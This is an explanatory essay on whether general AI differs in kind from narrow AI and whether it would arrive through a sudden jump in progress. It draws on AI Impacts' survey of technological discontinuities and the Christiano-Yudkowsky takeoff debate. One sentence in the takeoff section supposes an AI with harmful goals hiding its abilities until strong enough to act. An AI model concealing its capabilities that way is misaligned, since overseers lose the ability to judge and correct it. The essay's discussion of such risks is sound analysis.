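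Deutsch calls this kind of change a "jump to universality" in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Number systems provide another example. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits are enough to write any whole number when a digit's value depends on its position. In a 2024 interview, Naval's *The Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch says visitors from Alpha Centauri might have computers with more speed and memory than ours, but their computers would have no other advantages unless present physics is wrong.

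In these cases, people improve a limited system bit by bit, and at some point its repertoire stops being limited. Every real machine is still limited by its memory, since infinitely many programs are too large for it. But adding memory is straightforward once the design is right, and no amount of memory would have made the Difference Engine universal.

However, this sort of universality can't separate general AI from narrow AI, because even the simplest chess app runs on a universal computer. Deutsch therefore needs another jump, in what the program can do. He thinks people can understand anything that can be explained, and he expects AI to gain this ability in a single jump from something much less powerful. In his view, a chatbot that gets better at imitating people is not getting closer to this ability.

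### Whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, similarly argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, just as a machine either is or isn't Turing-complete.

Ruthenis thinks a general intelligence must be able to form a concept of anything at all and to plan with a new concept straight away. If you had forgotten how to play noughts and crosses, someone could tell you the rules and give you an hour to think before you faced an opponent who moves at random. You would probably win easily, because you could work out from the rules alone that the centre square is a good choice. Ruthenis believes animals can't do this. An animal that finds a new fruit has to taste it, and learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time.

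Ruthenis thinks that language models can't do it either, although they can appear to. If a prompt defines the made-up word "vulpnftj" as −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, a language model answers 2. According to Ruthenis, the model has a ready-made routine for arithmetic, with a slot for a variable's name. It also has more abstract routines for mathematics, philosophy and so on, each with its own slots. It can fill these slots in an enormous number of ways, but it can't make a new routine.

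A commenter on the post, cfoster0, interprets the comparison with computers differently. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells that are each on or off, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. This system can perform any computation that a computer can, although it is very slow and hard to program. If intelligence is similar, AI systems may have passed the threshold decades ago, and nearly all the useful progress comes from what they learn afterwards.

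cfoster0 also points out that we already know of planning methods that are universal in principle, such as AIXI, the theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Approximations to AIXI have not turned out to be especially capable. And over the decades, people have said that mathematics, strategy games, language and art each required some core of generality, only for engineers to build systems that do these things without it.

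Ruthenis replies that if people lacked a universal ability to understand, we would expect to find animals that succeed in ways we can't make sense of. We might watch an octopus perform a sequence of actions that always worked and never be able to find out why. But cfoster0 argues that animals and the rest of nature did start out incomprehensible, and that people came to understand them slowly, by pooling observations over many generations. cfoster0's explanation is better because it accounts for how long people took to understand nature. It is also hard to see how people could notice a gap in their own ability to form concepts.

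Ruthenis suggests that the general component might hardly change the system's behaviour at first, because it might begin with little computing power and older habits might often override it. A sharp change in how a system works could therefore show up as a gradual change in what it can do. Ruthenis nevertheless expects the delay to be short, because companies already train their models with far more computing power than a minimal general intelligence would need.

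One could also accept that universality is all-or-nothing and still expect no sudden jump in ability. A model's learned methods might become steadily more flexible until they covered everything. The last step would then be as small as the others, and the system just before it would be almost as useful as the one just after.

The claim is difficult to test, as Ruthenis admits. A model that plays a new game well might only be blending the strategies of similar games. Inventing a new science would be conclusive, but most people could not do that either. Researchers could instead train models only on texts from before a certain date, check which later discoveries they can make, and repeat the experiment with earlier and earlier dates. If general intelligence is all-or-nothing, some models should never get beyond discoveries close to what they already know, however much more training of the same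 kind they receive, while models with the extra ability should continue to more distant ones. If more training steadily increased how far a model's discoveries could go beyond what it already knew, Ruthenis would probably be wrong.

In 2023 Ruthenis also noted that language models had made no scientific breakthroughs. That is no longer a reason to think they lack general intelligence, because GPT-6 Astra contributed new mathematics to the work on prime numbers. Either Astra has the all-or-nothing property, or a system can do original research without it, in which case the property matters less than Ruthenis thought.

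### Parts that work only together

Tasks with many steps create a simpler kind of threshold. If a system completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 |
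| 0.99 | 82% | 69 |

A system that improves from 80% to 90% reliability on each step is still of little use for the whole task, because it fails seven times out of eight. If it then improves to 99%, it usually succeeds. Someone who looked only at completed tasks might think the system had acquired a new ability, although its error rate on each step had been falling all along.

The same progress looks steadier in the last column of the table. Each time the error rate halves, the length of task the system can manage roughly doubles. If the error rate halves at regular intervals, this length grows exponentially. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found roughly exponential growth in the length of tasks they can complete.

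The formula assumes that nobody catches the mistakes. Suppose that a system with 80% reliability learns to detect every mistake and gets one more try at each step. Each step then succeeds 96% of the time, and success on the 20-step task rises from 1% to 44%. The system is no better at any step on the first try, but being able to check its work makes its other skills far more useful. A checker that detects only half of the mistakes would still raise success to 8%, so even a weaker version of the missing part gives some of the benefit.

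Whole abilities can depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a job needs five abilities, including memory and planning, and the chance of doing it properly is the product of their scores. If memory scores 0.1 and the other four score 0.9, the system does the job properly about 7% of the time. Raising memory to 0.9 brings this to 59%. If the other four had previously improved from 0.45 to 0.9 while memory stayed at 0.1, the success rate would have risen only from 0.4% to 7%. An employer would hardly have noticed that earlier progress, even though it was just as necessary.

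Yudkowsky and Soares think the human threshold may have depended on many factors that each had to become good enough. They suggest that poor long-term memory may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once engineers fix it.

Goertzel calls his more detailed theory cognitive synergy. He thinks that a general mind has several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and past events, and a different way of learning for each. Any of these methods used alone soon faces more possibilities than it can search, but in a well-designed system the others help it. For instance, a program trying to prove something could recall a similar past case and use it to decide which steps to try first.

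Goertzel uses this theory to explain why partial progress toward general AI is hard to measure. A system with most of the right parts may perform poorly because those parts need the missing ones to work well. On any particular test, it may also do worse than a narrow program designed for that test. So engineers could be close to general AI without having impressive results.

This may be true, but it also gives a project that is making no progress an excuse for its poor results. Its defenders should therefore say in advance which parts are missing and how much adding them will improve performance. They could also remove parts from a working system, one at a time. If each removal causes only a modest loss, the parts do not depend on each other in the way the theory requires. If removing any one of them makes performance collapse, that would support the theory.

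AI Impacts compares this kind of progress to writing a word processor, because half a word processor is not a useful step towards a whole one. With most technologies, though, people can do the parts that the technology can't. If an agent is reliable at 18 of 20 steps and a person does the other two, a company can benefit from the agent long before it can do the whole job. The change is likely to be more abrupt when people can't do the missing parts, perhaps because the work is too fast for them or because they can't tell which steps have gone wrong.

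### Whether humans differ from apes in kind

Human evolution is the only known case in which gradual change produced a general intelligence like ours. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He argued that animals have simple forms of memory, attention, curiosity and reason. He also thought that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a person, and that other species fill that wider gap with countless small gradations.

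The cognitive scientists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disagreed in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They accepted that humans evolved from other apes by small steps, but argued that human and animal minds work in importantly different ways. In their view, only humans can reason about the roles things play in a relation, separately from the things themselves. A person understands that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" describe the same relation with the roles reversed, and can apply the same pattern to countries or chess pieces.

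Penn and his co-authors supported this by reinterpreting experiments that seemed to show the opposite. Pigeons can learn to tell a screen of 16 identical pictures from a screen of 16 different ones, which looks like a grasp of "same" and "different", but they do badly when there are only two pictures. Penn and his co-authors explained this with entropy, a measure of variety that equals log₂ *n* for *n* different pictures. Sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4 and two have an entropy of 1, while identical pictures always have an entropy of 0. A bird that responds to variety will therefore find the 16-picture screens easy to tell apart and the two-picture screens hard, whereas someone who understands "same" needs only two pictures.

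Other evidence suggests that the difference between ape and human minds is less sharp. Some chimpanzees that had learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different" could match one pair of identical objects with another pair of identical objects, while chimpanzees without this training generally failed. Penn and his co-authors replied that the apes could have solved this task too by comparing amounts of variety. The psychologist Dedre Gentner concluded instead that symbols help both apes and people to think about relations. If she is right, part of the apparent difference in mental machinery comes from having a language.

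Gradual descent is compatible with a difference in kind as well as the difference in degree that Darwin inferred from it. Suppose our ancestors' ability to handle relations grew by small steps until it covered roles in general. Then Darwin would be right about how the ability arose, and Penn and his co-authors would be right that we have something apes lack.

### From apes to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares infer that AI could go through a similar change. They point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main structures and differ anatomically mainly in size, with ours three or four times larger. People reached the moon without an extra brain module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, and if that was enough to produce an enormous gap in ability, making AI models a few times larger might have a similar effect. They admit that nobody knows how near that point is, and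 that AI might first need an entirely new design.

Christiano gave the best-known reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and for most of history better general intelligence contributed little to either, so chimpanzees were under little selection for it. People are better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin than at science. Christiano thinks that when conditions changed and general intelligence became more useful, evolution improved it quickly but continuously.

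A graph of intelligence over time could be misleading if the strength of selection for intelligence changed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that for nine million years intelligence is only a by-product of selection for other traits and rises by one point every million years. It then becomes a main target of selection and rises by 20 points in the next million years. The graph is nearly flat and then turns sharply upward. But if selection for intelligence was also 20 times as strong in the last million years, each unit of selection produced the same gain throughout, and no threshold was involved.

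Unlike evolution, AI companies have been trying to build useful, general systems for years. If Christiano is right, they should be able to make systems that resemble humans but are somewhat worse at everything. AI Impacts similarly concludes that evolution could have produced an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain and weaker versions of human abilities if it had been selecting for them. The eight models Brown and colleagues trained fit Christiano's prediction quite well, because the smaller ones could mostly do the same kinds of tasks as GPT-3, but less accurately.

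The reply doesn't account for developers changing what they train for. Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that companies had trained language models to predict text and had hardly tried to make them pursue goals. Ruthenis expected the first model successfully trained to pursue goals to be very powerful, because the models already knew so much. This would resemble evolution suddenly starting to select for intelligence in an animal that already had a large brain. Christiano accepts that such shifts can happen within the training of a single model, but doubts that they happen to the field as a whole, where many groups are trying many approaches at once. His answer is convincing as long as no important approach goes untried until models are very large.

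### One ancestry, several curves

The human case is strongest as evidence about the development path. An unbroken series of parents and children connects us to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, so small steps can lead from a mind without science to one with it. Each of those ancestors had to survive and reproduce, and natural selection doesn't preserve parts because they will be useful later. This counts against the idea that general intelligence needs many parts that are useless until the last one is in place. However, the parts could have been useful for other purposes at first, as feathers probably were before birds could fly.

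But the existence of such a path doesn't mean that AI developers are on it or that it is the easiest one. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School published in abridged form, Deutsch instead argued from the same ancestry that general AI may need only one more idea, because human and chimpanzee DNA differ so little. Yet a small genetic change can have large effects by making an existing structure grow for longer, so the small difference in DNA also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that humans have a larger version of the same brain.

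Human evolution provides less evidence about a common scale. Brain size, the most obvious measure, is not enough to explain human abilities, because an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to two-year-old children and chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children did much better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone. A researcher who saw only the results on space, quantities and causes would find no sign that one of the two species could develop physics.

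This fits the view that much of the human advantage belongs to groups. cfoster0 argues that language allowed people to keep what others had learned and add to it, and AI Impacts likewise doubts that individual intelligence explains most of our success. In the nuclear comparison, *k* for human knowledge may have exceeded 1 when people began to pass on discoveries faster than they lost them. As Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out, this threshold is unlikely to work the same way for AI, because language models start out learning from the written record of human culture.

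The shape of the progress curve depends on what we measure. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Assuming 25-year generations, they grew by an average of about a thousandth of one percent per generation, far too little for anyone to notice. Technology followed a different curve. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, long after brains had stopped growing. The fastest technological progress therefore can't be a direct result of larger brains.

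Deutsch thinks that people could create explanations throughout this period but hardly used the ability to innovate. He argues that they could not have copied behaviour as complicated as making clothes and fires without understanding what each step was for. If they had benefited mainly from inventing things, he reasons, progress would have been rapid from the start, but technology barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He concludes that evolution favoured larger memories and better imitation because they preserved useful traditions, and that early societies brutally suppressed new ideas. The slow pace of early technology is well established, but his explanation for it is more speculative, since archaeologists can rarely tell how a group treated its inventors. Small populations that often lost their discoveries could also have progressed this slowly, although Deutsch denies that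 population was ever the biggest factor, citing the achievements of ancient Athens.

Either way, the ability came long before most of its effects. If AI followed the same pattern, a system could cross an important threshold and show little sign of it until other conditions were right. The delay would probably be much shorter, though, because developers look for new uses as soon as a model is ready, and they can copy a successful system in hours.

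## Whether a difference in kind implies a jump in progress

Our ancestors seem to have gained a new kind of ability long before most of its effects appeared. People who expect general AI to arrive suddenly often assume instead that a new kind of system brings an immediate jump in progress. To test that assumption, we need a way to identify a jump and measure its size.

### Sizing a jump in years

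AI Impacts calls an advance a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. In its example, the rating of the best chess program rose in 2007 by as much as it would have in a little over five years at the earlier rate.

Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

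The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends on how we extend the old trend. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that does the same job as one unit weight of the explosive. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that this figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 in 1945. If we extend the old trend as a straight line, it gains 0.0015 a year and would have needed three million years to reach 4,500. If effectiveness instead doubles every 500 years, it would have needed about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years.

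The jump in explosives is enormous on any of these assumptions, but other jumps nearly disappear when the assumption changes. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if we expect ships to grow at a steady percentage rate. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if we extend that curve instead, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

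### Why the first general AI doesn't count as a jump

AI Impacts sets aside measures that start at zero. For example, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production. Since there had been no earlier progress, this counted as infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. Every measure that starts at zero makes such a jump when it first rises, whether or not anything important has happened.

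The number of general AI systems stays at zero until someone builds one, and then it jumps, even if that system is barely better than the one before it. Any difference in kind implies a jump in this trivial sense, because the number of things with the new property must go from zero to at least one.

A claim about a jump in progress is more informative when it concerns a measure that was already changing, such as the share of office work AI can do or the money companies earn from AI. The first general system could leave both almost unchanged.

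### Four combinations of kind and jump

Past technologies show that a difference in kind and a jump in progress can each occur without the other. In this table, a technology differs in kind from its predecessors if it works by a process that none of them used.

| | Jump | No jump of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **New kind** | Nuclear weapons: energy released per unit of weight | Optical fibre: total capacity of transatlantic cables |
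| **Same kind** | The *Great Eastern*: weight of ships | Chess programs from 1984 to 2018: rating of the best program |

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while the first nuclear weapons split atomic nuclei, which store far more energy for their weight. That difference in kind helps explain the jump, but it was not the only cause. Grace points out that by the time physicists understood such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. If physicists had known about fission a century earlier and worked on it with small budgets, weaker devices might have come first, although the need for a critical mass would have limited how weak they could be.

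Transatlantic cables carried electrical signals through copper before 1980 and light through glass fibre afterwards. This change of process was as clear as the one from TNT to fission, yet AI Impacts found that the cables' total capacity grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018.

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* on existing principles but made it about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

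Changing the measure can also move a technology from one column of the table to the other. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the past trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they were a cheaper source of explosive power than TNT, though its evidence on cost is weak.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridges to superconductors. It classes a jump as large if it represents at least 100 years' progress at the earlier rate. It also classes a jump as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point falls well outside any plausible continuation of it.

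- 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more.
- 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large and robust jump.
- Ten events caused all the large and robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons.
- On average, large and robust jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

These figures overstate how often technologies jump. AI Impacts (2019) chose cases without a formal procedure, and its researchers were looking for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so the group treats 32% as a loose upper limit. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count of "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. On the post's assumption that a third of those would prove large and robust on closer study, the share would be 8%.

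Both percentages cover long stretches of history, but the question about AI concerns the next few years or decades. The trends in AI Impacts' survey averaged about one large and robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in any 20-year period is about 2%. This is probably too low for a modern technology, because the average includes many ancient centuries with poor data, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

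We also can't use the survey to estimate how much a new kind of technology raises the chance of a jump. Several of the ten events did involve a new kind, such as a telegraph cable or an aeroplane replacing a ship. But AI Impacts started with suspected jumps, and to estimate the effect, researchers would have to start with a list of new kinds of technology and count how many came with a jump.

The survey is more useful as a guide to where jumps happen. Measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while all the other measures had 0.7. The Paris Gun of the First World War, for example, fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that Grace knows of was about one mile. But it was inaccurate, its shells were small and its barrel soon wore out. Its makers gave up the qualities that usually matter in a gun for one that nobody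 had needed before. If AI follows this pattern, jumps should be more common on narrow tests that few developers have tried to pass than in overall usefulness.

### Jumps that someone could have predicted

A new technology can improve for years without affecting a record because it falls short in some other way. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that ocean liners didn't average across the Atlantic until about 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. But it could fly only short distances. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained speed as well as range, and the first to cross nonstop, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

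Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first to succeed was certain to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace notes that someone following the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump.

AI could jump in the same way, and a falling error rate would be the warning sign. An agent might become faster and more knowledgeable for years while still too unreliable to work alone, then outdo people by a wide margin once it was reliable enough.

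A jump can also signal faster progress to come. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change of speed coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, progress may not return to its old pace after a jump.

### Reasons to expect an exception

Progress in general AI might be more likely to jump than progress in other technologies. Katja Grace began collecting arguments for this in 2018, and AI Impacts published them with replies. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she wrote that she did not yet find any of them very compelling, but that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the question disagreed.

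If intelligence depends on a single simple idea, researchers might make enormous progress in one step by finding it. Some people think the mental moves needed to play Go are nearly all that most intellectual work requires. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It would change its mind if there were strong reasons to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and if simple inventions turned out to cause jumps often. The argument also works only if nobody has the algorithm yet. Some of its supporters suspect that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, already is the algorithm. In that case, most of the remaining work is adding computing power, which we would normally expect to bring gradual progress.

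General AI might start at a high level on some measure that nobody has tracked before. The first aeroplane, for example, was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of smaller ones first. AI Impacts replies that if the measure mattered, a broader and older measure would jump too. For instance, an AI with a new trait that transformed the economy would also cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been trying to improve for centuries. The group would find the argument for a high start stronger if someone found an important counterexample, or if history showed that technologies that eventually become valuable tend to start high.

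This reply makes the survey relevant again, because the survey suggests that jumps on broad and valuable measures are uncommon, though it does not rule them out.

**Uneven skills.** To replace a person in a job, a system has to be good enough at every part of it. By the time its weakest skill is good enough, its other skills may be far better than a person's. A self-driving car that is safe enough to sell might notice cyclists much more reliably than any human driver, so cycling could suddenly become safer when such cars go on sale. AI Impacts replies that if this argument were right, large jumps would be common, because one process often replaces another, but they are not. People can also adopt some of a system's strong skills before it replaces them, as drivers did when they started to navigate by computer, though they can't borrow a computer's reaction speed. AI Impacts would reconsider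 if it had overlooked a pattern of such jumps elsewhere, or if there were a special reason to expect them with AGI.

This argument fits today's AI systems best of the three, because their abilities are so uneven. If it is right, progress will jump in particular kinds of work at different times, rather than in everything at once.

One argument for a jump in progress is that once a company has one general AI system, it can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying can therefore enlarge a jump but not cause one. If the previous AI model was nearly as good and already had millions of copies, the new model's copies add little.

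**Payoff thresholds.** A small technical improvement can have a large effect, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people who see such a reward coming will spend more to reach it. If a gun that fires at 500 metres a second were worth a hundred times as much as a slower one, manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to develop it. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, and value for money would hardly change. The group says it has not thoroughly tested this theoretical argument. The argument also requires people to know where the threshold is, and nobody knows where it is for general AI.

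### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Much of the debate about jumps in AI progress has been between Christiano and Yudkowsky, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes it in detail. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Christiano argues that whenever people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. That version would still have been useful, so somebody would have built it. He applies this to the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Annual growth would go from about 3% to about 19% before it reached 100%. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

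Yudkowsky replies that a curve can look smooth in hindsight and still surprise people on the measures they care about. The account illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is constant, but nobody knows at the time which quantity to plot.

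Yudkowsky also doubts that weaker versions always come first. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also cites AlphaGo, which was far better than earlier Go programs, and the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that could fly under control rather than a bigger version of one that almost could.

Christiano says AlphaGo came as a surprise because too few people were working on such programs to fill in the steps between them. He therefore expects fewer such surprises as investment grows, which makes his view easier to test. In their debate, he and Yudkowsky considered a future in which investment in AI reached hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Investment has since reached that scale. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,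 a review for the RAND Corporation, put spending on AI infrastructure by companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. If large jumps in general usefulness still happen often, Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo will look weak.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether weaker AI systems would noticeably affect the economy. Yudkowsky thinks governments may delay useful products, such as self-driving cars, until it is too late for them to serve as a warning. An AI system with harmful goals might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Either would keep economic growth low while AI continued to improve, so Christiano's prediction about the economy could be wrong even if he were right about the technology.

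Christiano says that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts the order but asks how long the interval will be, since "before" could mean five years or five days. He also thinks a small change near the point where improvement sustains itself could make a huge difference to the results. The account sides mostly with Christiano here. AI programs that helped people write code already sped up AI research a little, so Yudkowsky has to assume a long gap in which better systems bring almost no extra benefit, followed by a sudden leap. That is possible, but such a specific claim needs its own evidence.

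Evidence is hard to find because Christiano predicts steady growth and Yudkowsky predicts steady growth until a sudden catastrophe. Years of smooth progress are therefore only weak evidence against Yudkowsky. The two took months to agree on a question to bet on, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Fast progress without a jump

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, since even economic growth of 19% a year would be far beyond anything the world has experienced. The speed of progress is a separate question from whether it is continuous.

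Suppose the world economy doubles in 16 years, then in 8, 4, 2 and 1. Growth never jumps, and someone who understood the pattern could predict every step. If the halving continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within 32 years. Real growth would hit some limit first, but it could become very fast before then. This economy passes Christiano's test because the four-year doubling ends in year 28 and the one-year doubling begins in year 30, but governments would have only two years between them.

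Progress can also be slow after a jump. According to Grace, the tallest human structures took about seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres. Then the Egyptians built the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, and within about a century they reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

The argument for an intelligence explosion is mainly about the speed of progress. If AI systems become better than people at AI research, progress may well become very rapid, and Christiano agrees. He and Yudkowsky disagree more about how much the world will have changed by then. The argument implies a jump only if AI's contribution to its own improvement also goes from almost nothing to decisive with few useful stages in between. A difference in kind between narrow and general AI does not establish this, since narrow systems could be doing much of the research before general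 AI exists.

People also measure takeoff in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it fast if it takes minutes to days and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Christiano measures it by economic output. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two measures can differ if abilities grow quickly inside a laboratory before the company releases anything. Improvement that researchers there saw as continuous over several months could look like a jump to everyone else on the day of release.

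### Does the choice of measure decide everything?

If nuclear weapons jump on one measure and not on another, the dispute may seem to depend on which measure we plot. The same problem arose in the debate over GPT-3. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the account, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that perplexity doesn't indicate which abilities will appear at which level. A model might be useless at one value and impressive at a slightly lower one.

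Yudkowsky thinks this makes smooth trends nearly useless for predicting what matters. He argues that we could tell where the important thresholds lie on the curve only if we had already watched the same process on other planets. Christiano replies that he is happy to predict other quantities too, such as revenue, jobs or any existing benchmark. He says that if Yudkowsky thinks none of these measures the right thing, Yudkowsky should propose something that does.

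Both have a point. Nobody could have predicted from a smooth perplexity curve when a model would be able to do original mathematics. But someone who predicts a jump without naming a measure can't be wrong, because some measure will always jump.

Redrawing a graph on a different scale can change how steep it looks, but it can't supply missing cases. Before 1945 nobody had an explosive with a relative effectiveness of 100, and that is still true if we plot the logarithm. Christiano's claim that slightly weaker AI systems will come first is likewise about which systems will exist, so it could turn out to be false whatever scale we use.

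We can also rule out measures chosen only to produce or hide a jump. AI Impacts disregards measures that are convoluted, needlessly specific (such as miles travelled by a particular brand of scooter), or that nobody is trying to improve. It raises this last criterion for AlphaZero, which may have been a jump in the ability to play several games with one system, but says it has not investigated how much effort people had put into that before.

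The choice of measure should depend on the question, so two people can measure progress differently and both be right. In comments on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one person argues that the physics of the chain reaction does not fully explain why nuclear weapons appeared so suddenly, because scaling up the production of uranium and plutonium was part of the work. Another objects to choosing a measure and a period "in order to fit a narrative". Someone planning a weapons programme can sensibly measure the amount of material produced, which can rise before there is any bomb, but someone deciding whether a city is safe from a single aircraft needs to know the power of the largest bomb the aircraft can carry, which jumped in 1945.

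The dispute about AI is therefore empty only if people choose their measures after seeing the results. Christiano chose the measure for his prediction about the economy in advance, and the prediction could turn out to be false. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave it a 69% chance of being true, then lowered that by about four percentage points after the debate.

### Whether trends can forecast general AI

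Sarma and colleagues note that extending a trend assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. If general AI arrives with a jump in the measure a forecaster tracks, the date predicted from the trend will be too late.

Even if progress is continuous, a forecaster has to know what level counts as general AI. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, where length is the time skilled people need for them. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, when it reached nearly five hours. At that pace, it would reach a 40-hour working week after three more doublings, or 21 months, and a 2,000-hour working year after between eight and nine doublings, or about five years. So even if the trend were perfectly smooth, two people who disagreed about whether general AI requires week-long or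 year-long tasks would give dates more than three years apart.

A trend in a narrow measure, such as chess ratings, helps predict progress toward general AI only if the measure reflects something that general AI needs. Knowing that two systems differ in kind isn't enough to tell whether the measure does.

### Whether there will be weaker systems to learn from

If progress is continuous, researchers can study systems slightly less capable than the ones they worry about, and governments can respond to problems while they are small. Researchers could also use each generation of AI to help check the next, because the two would differ only modestly. After a large jump, the older systems might be too weak to evaluate the new one. People who expect a jump therefore put more weight on finding safety methods in advance, even though there would be no similar system to test them on.

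Continuous progress is not necessarily safer. Raemon, a LessWrong user, comments that the smooth scenario is potentially more frightening, because the world would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and fairly simple AI systems might cause a disaster before anyone had built the more advanced ones. Weaker systems also help only if there is time to learn from them. In the example of the accelerating economy, the later generations would arrive faster than most governments pass laws.

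### Whether AGI is worth forecasting

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues describe the objection that AI abilities are too uneven for there to be a single threshold. A system that outdoes people in 80% of fields may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on how hard the other 20% are. They reply that the definition is still coherent if AGI means matching experts at every task. This is right, but under that definition a system's weakest ability determines whether it qualifies, so it could transform most of the economy long before it counted as AGI.

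Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AGI is not a milestone*, expect the effects of AI to spread slowly. Sarma and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Kapoor among other research, compare AI with electricity, which took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories first adopted it. They add that software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and that very capable AI might help with its own adoption.

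The first system with an ability, its widespread use, and its measurable effect on society are separate events. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116.

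Whether there is a jump also affects how much the date of AGI matters and how well trends can predict it. If progress is smooth, trends can help us estimate the date, but the exact year matters little because the first system to meet the definition will be only slightly better than its predecessor. If there is a jump, the date matters a great deal, but trends are a poor way to predict it.

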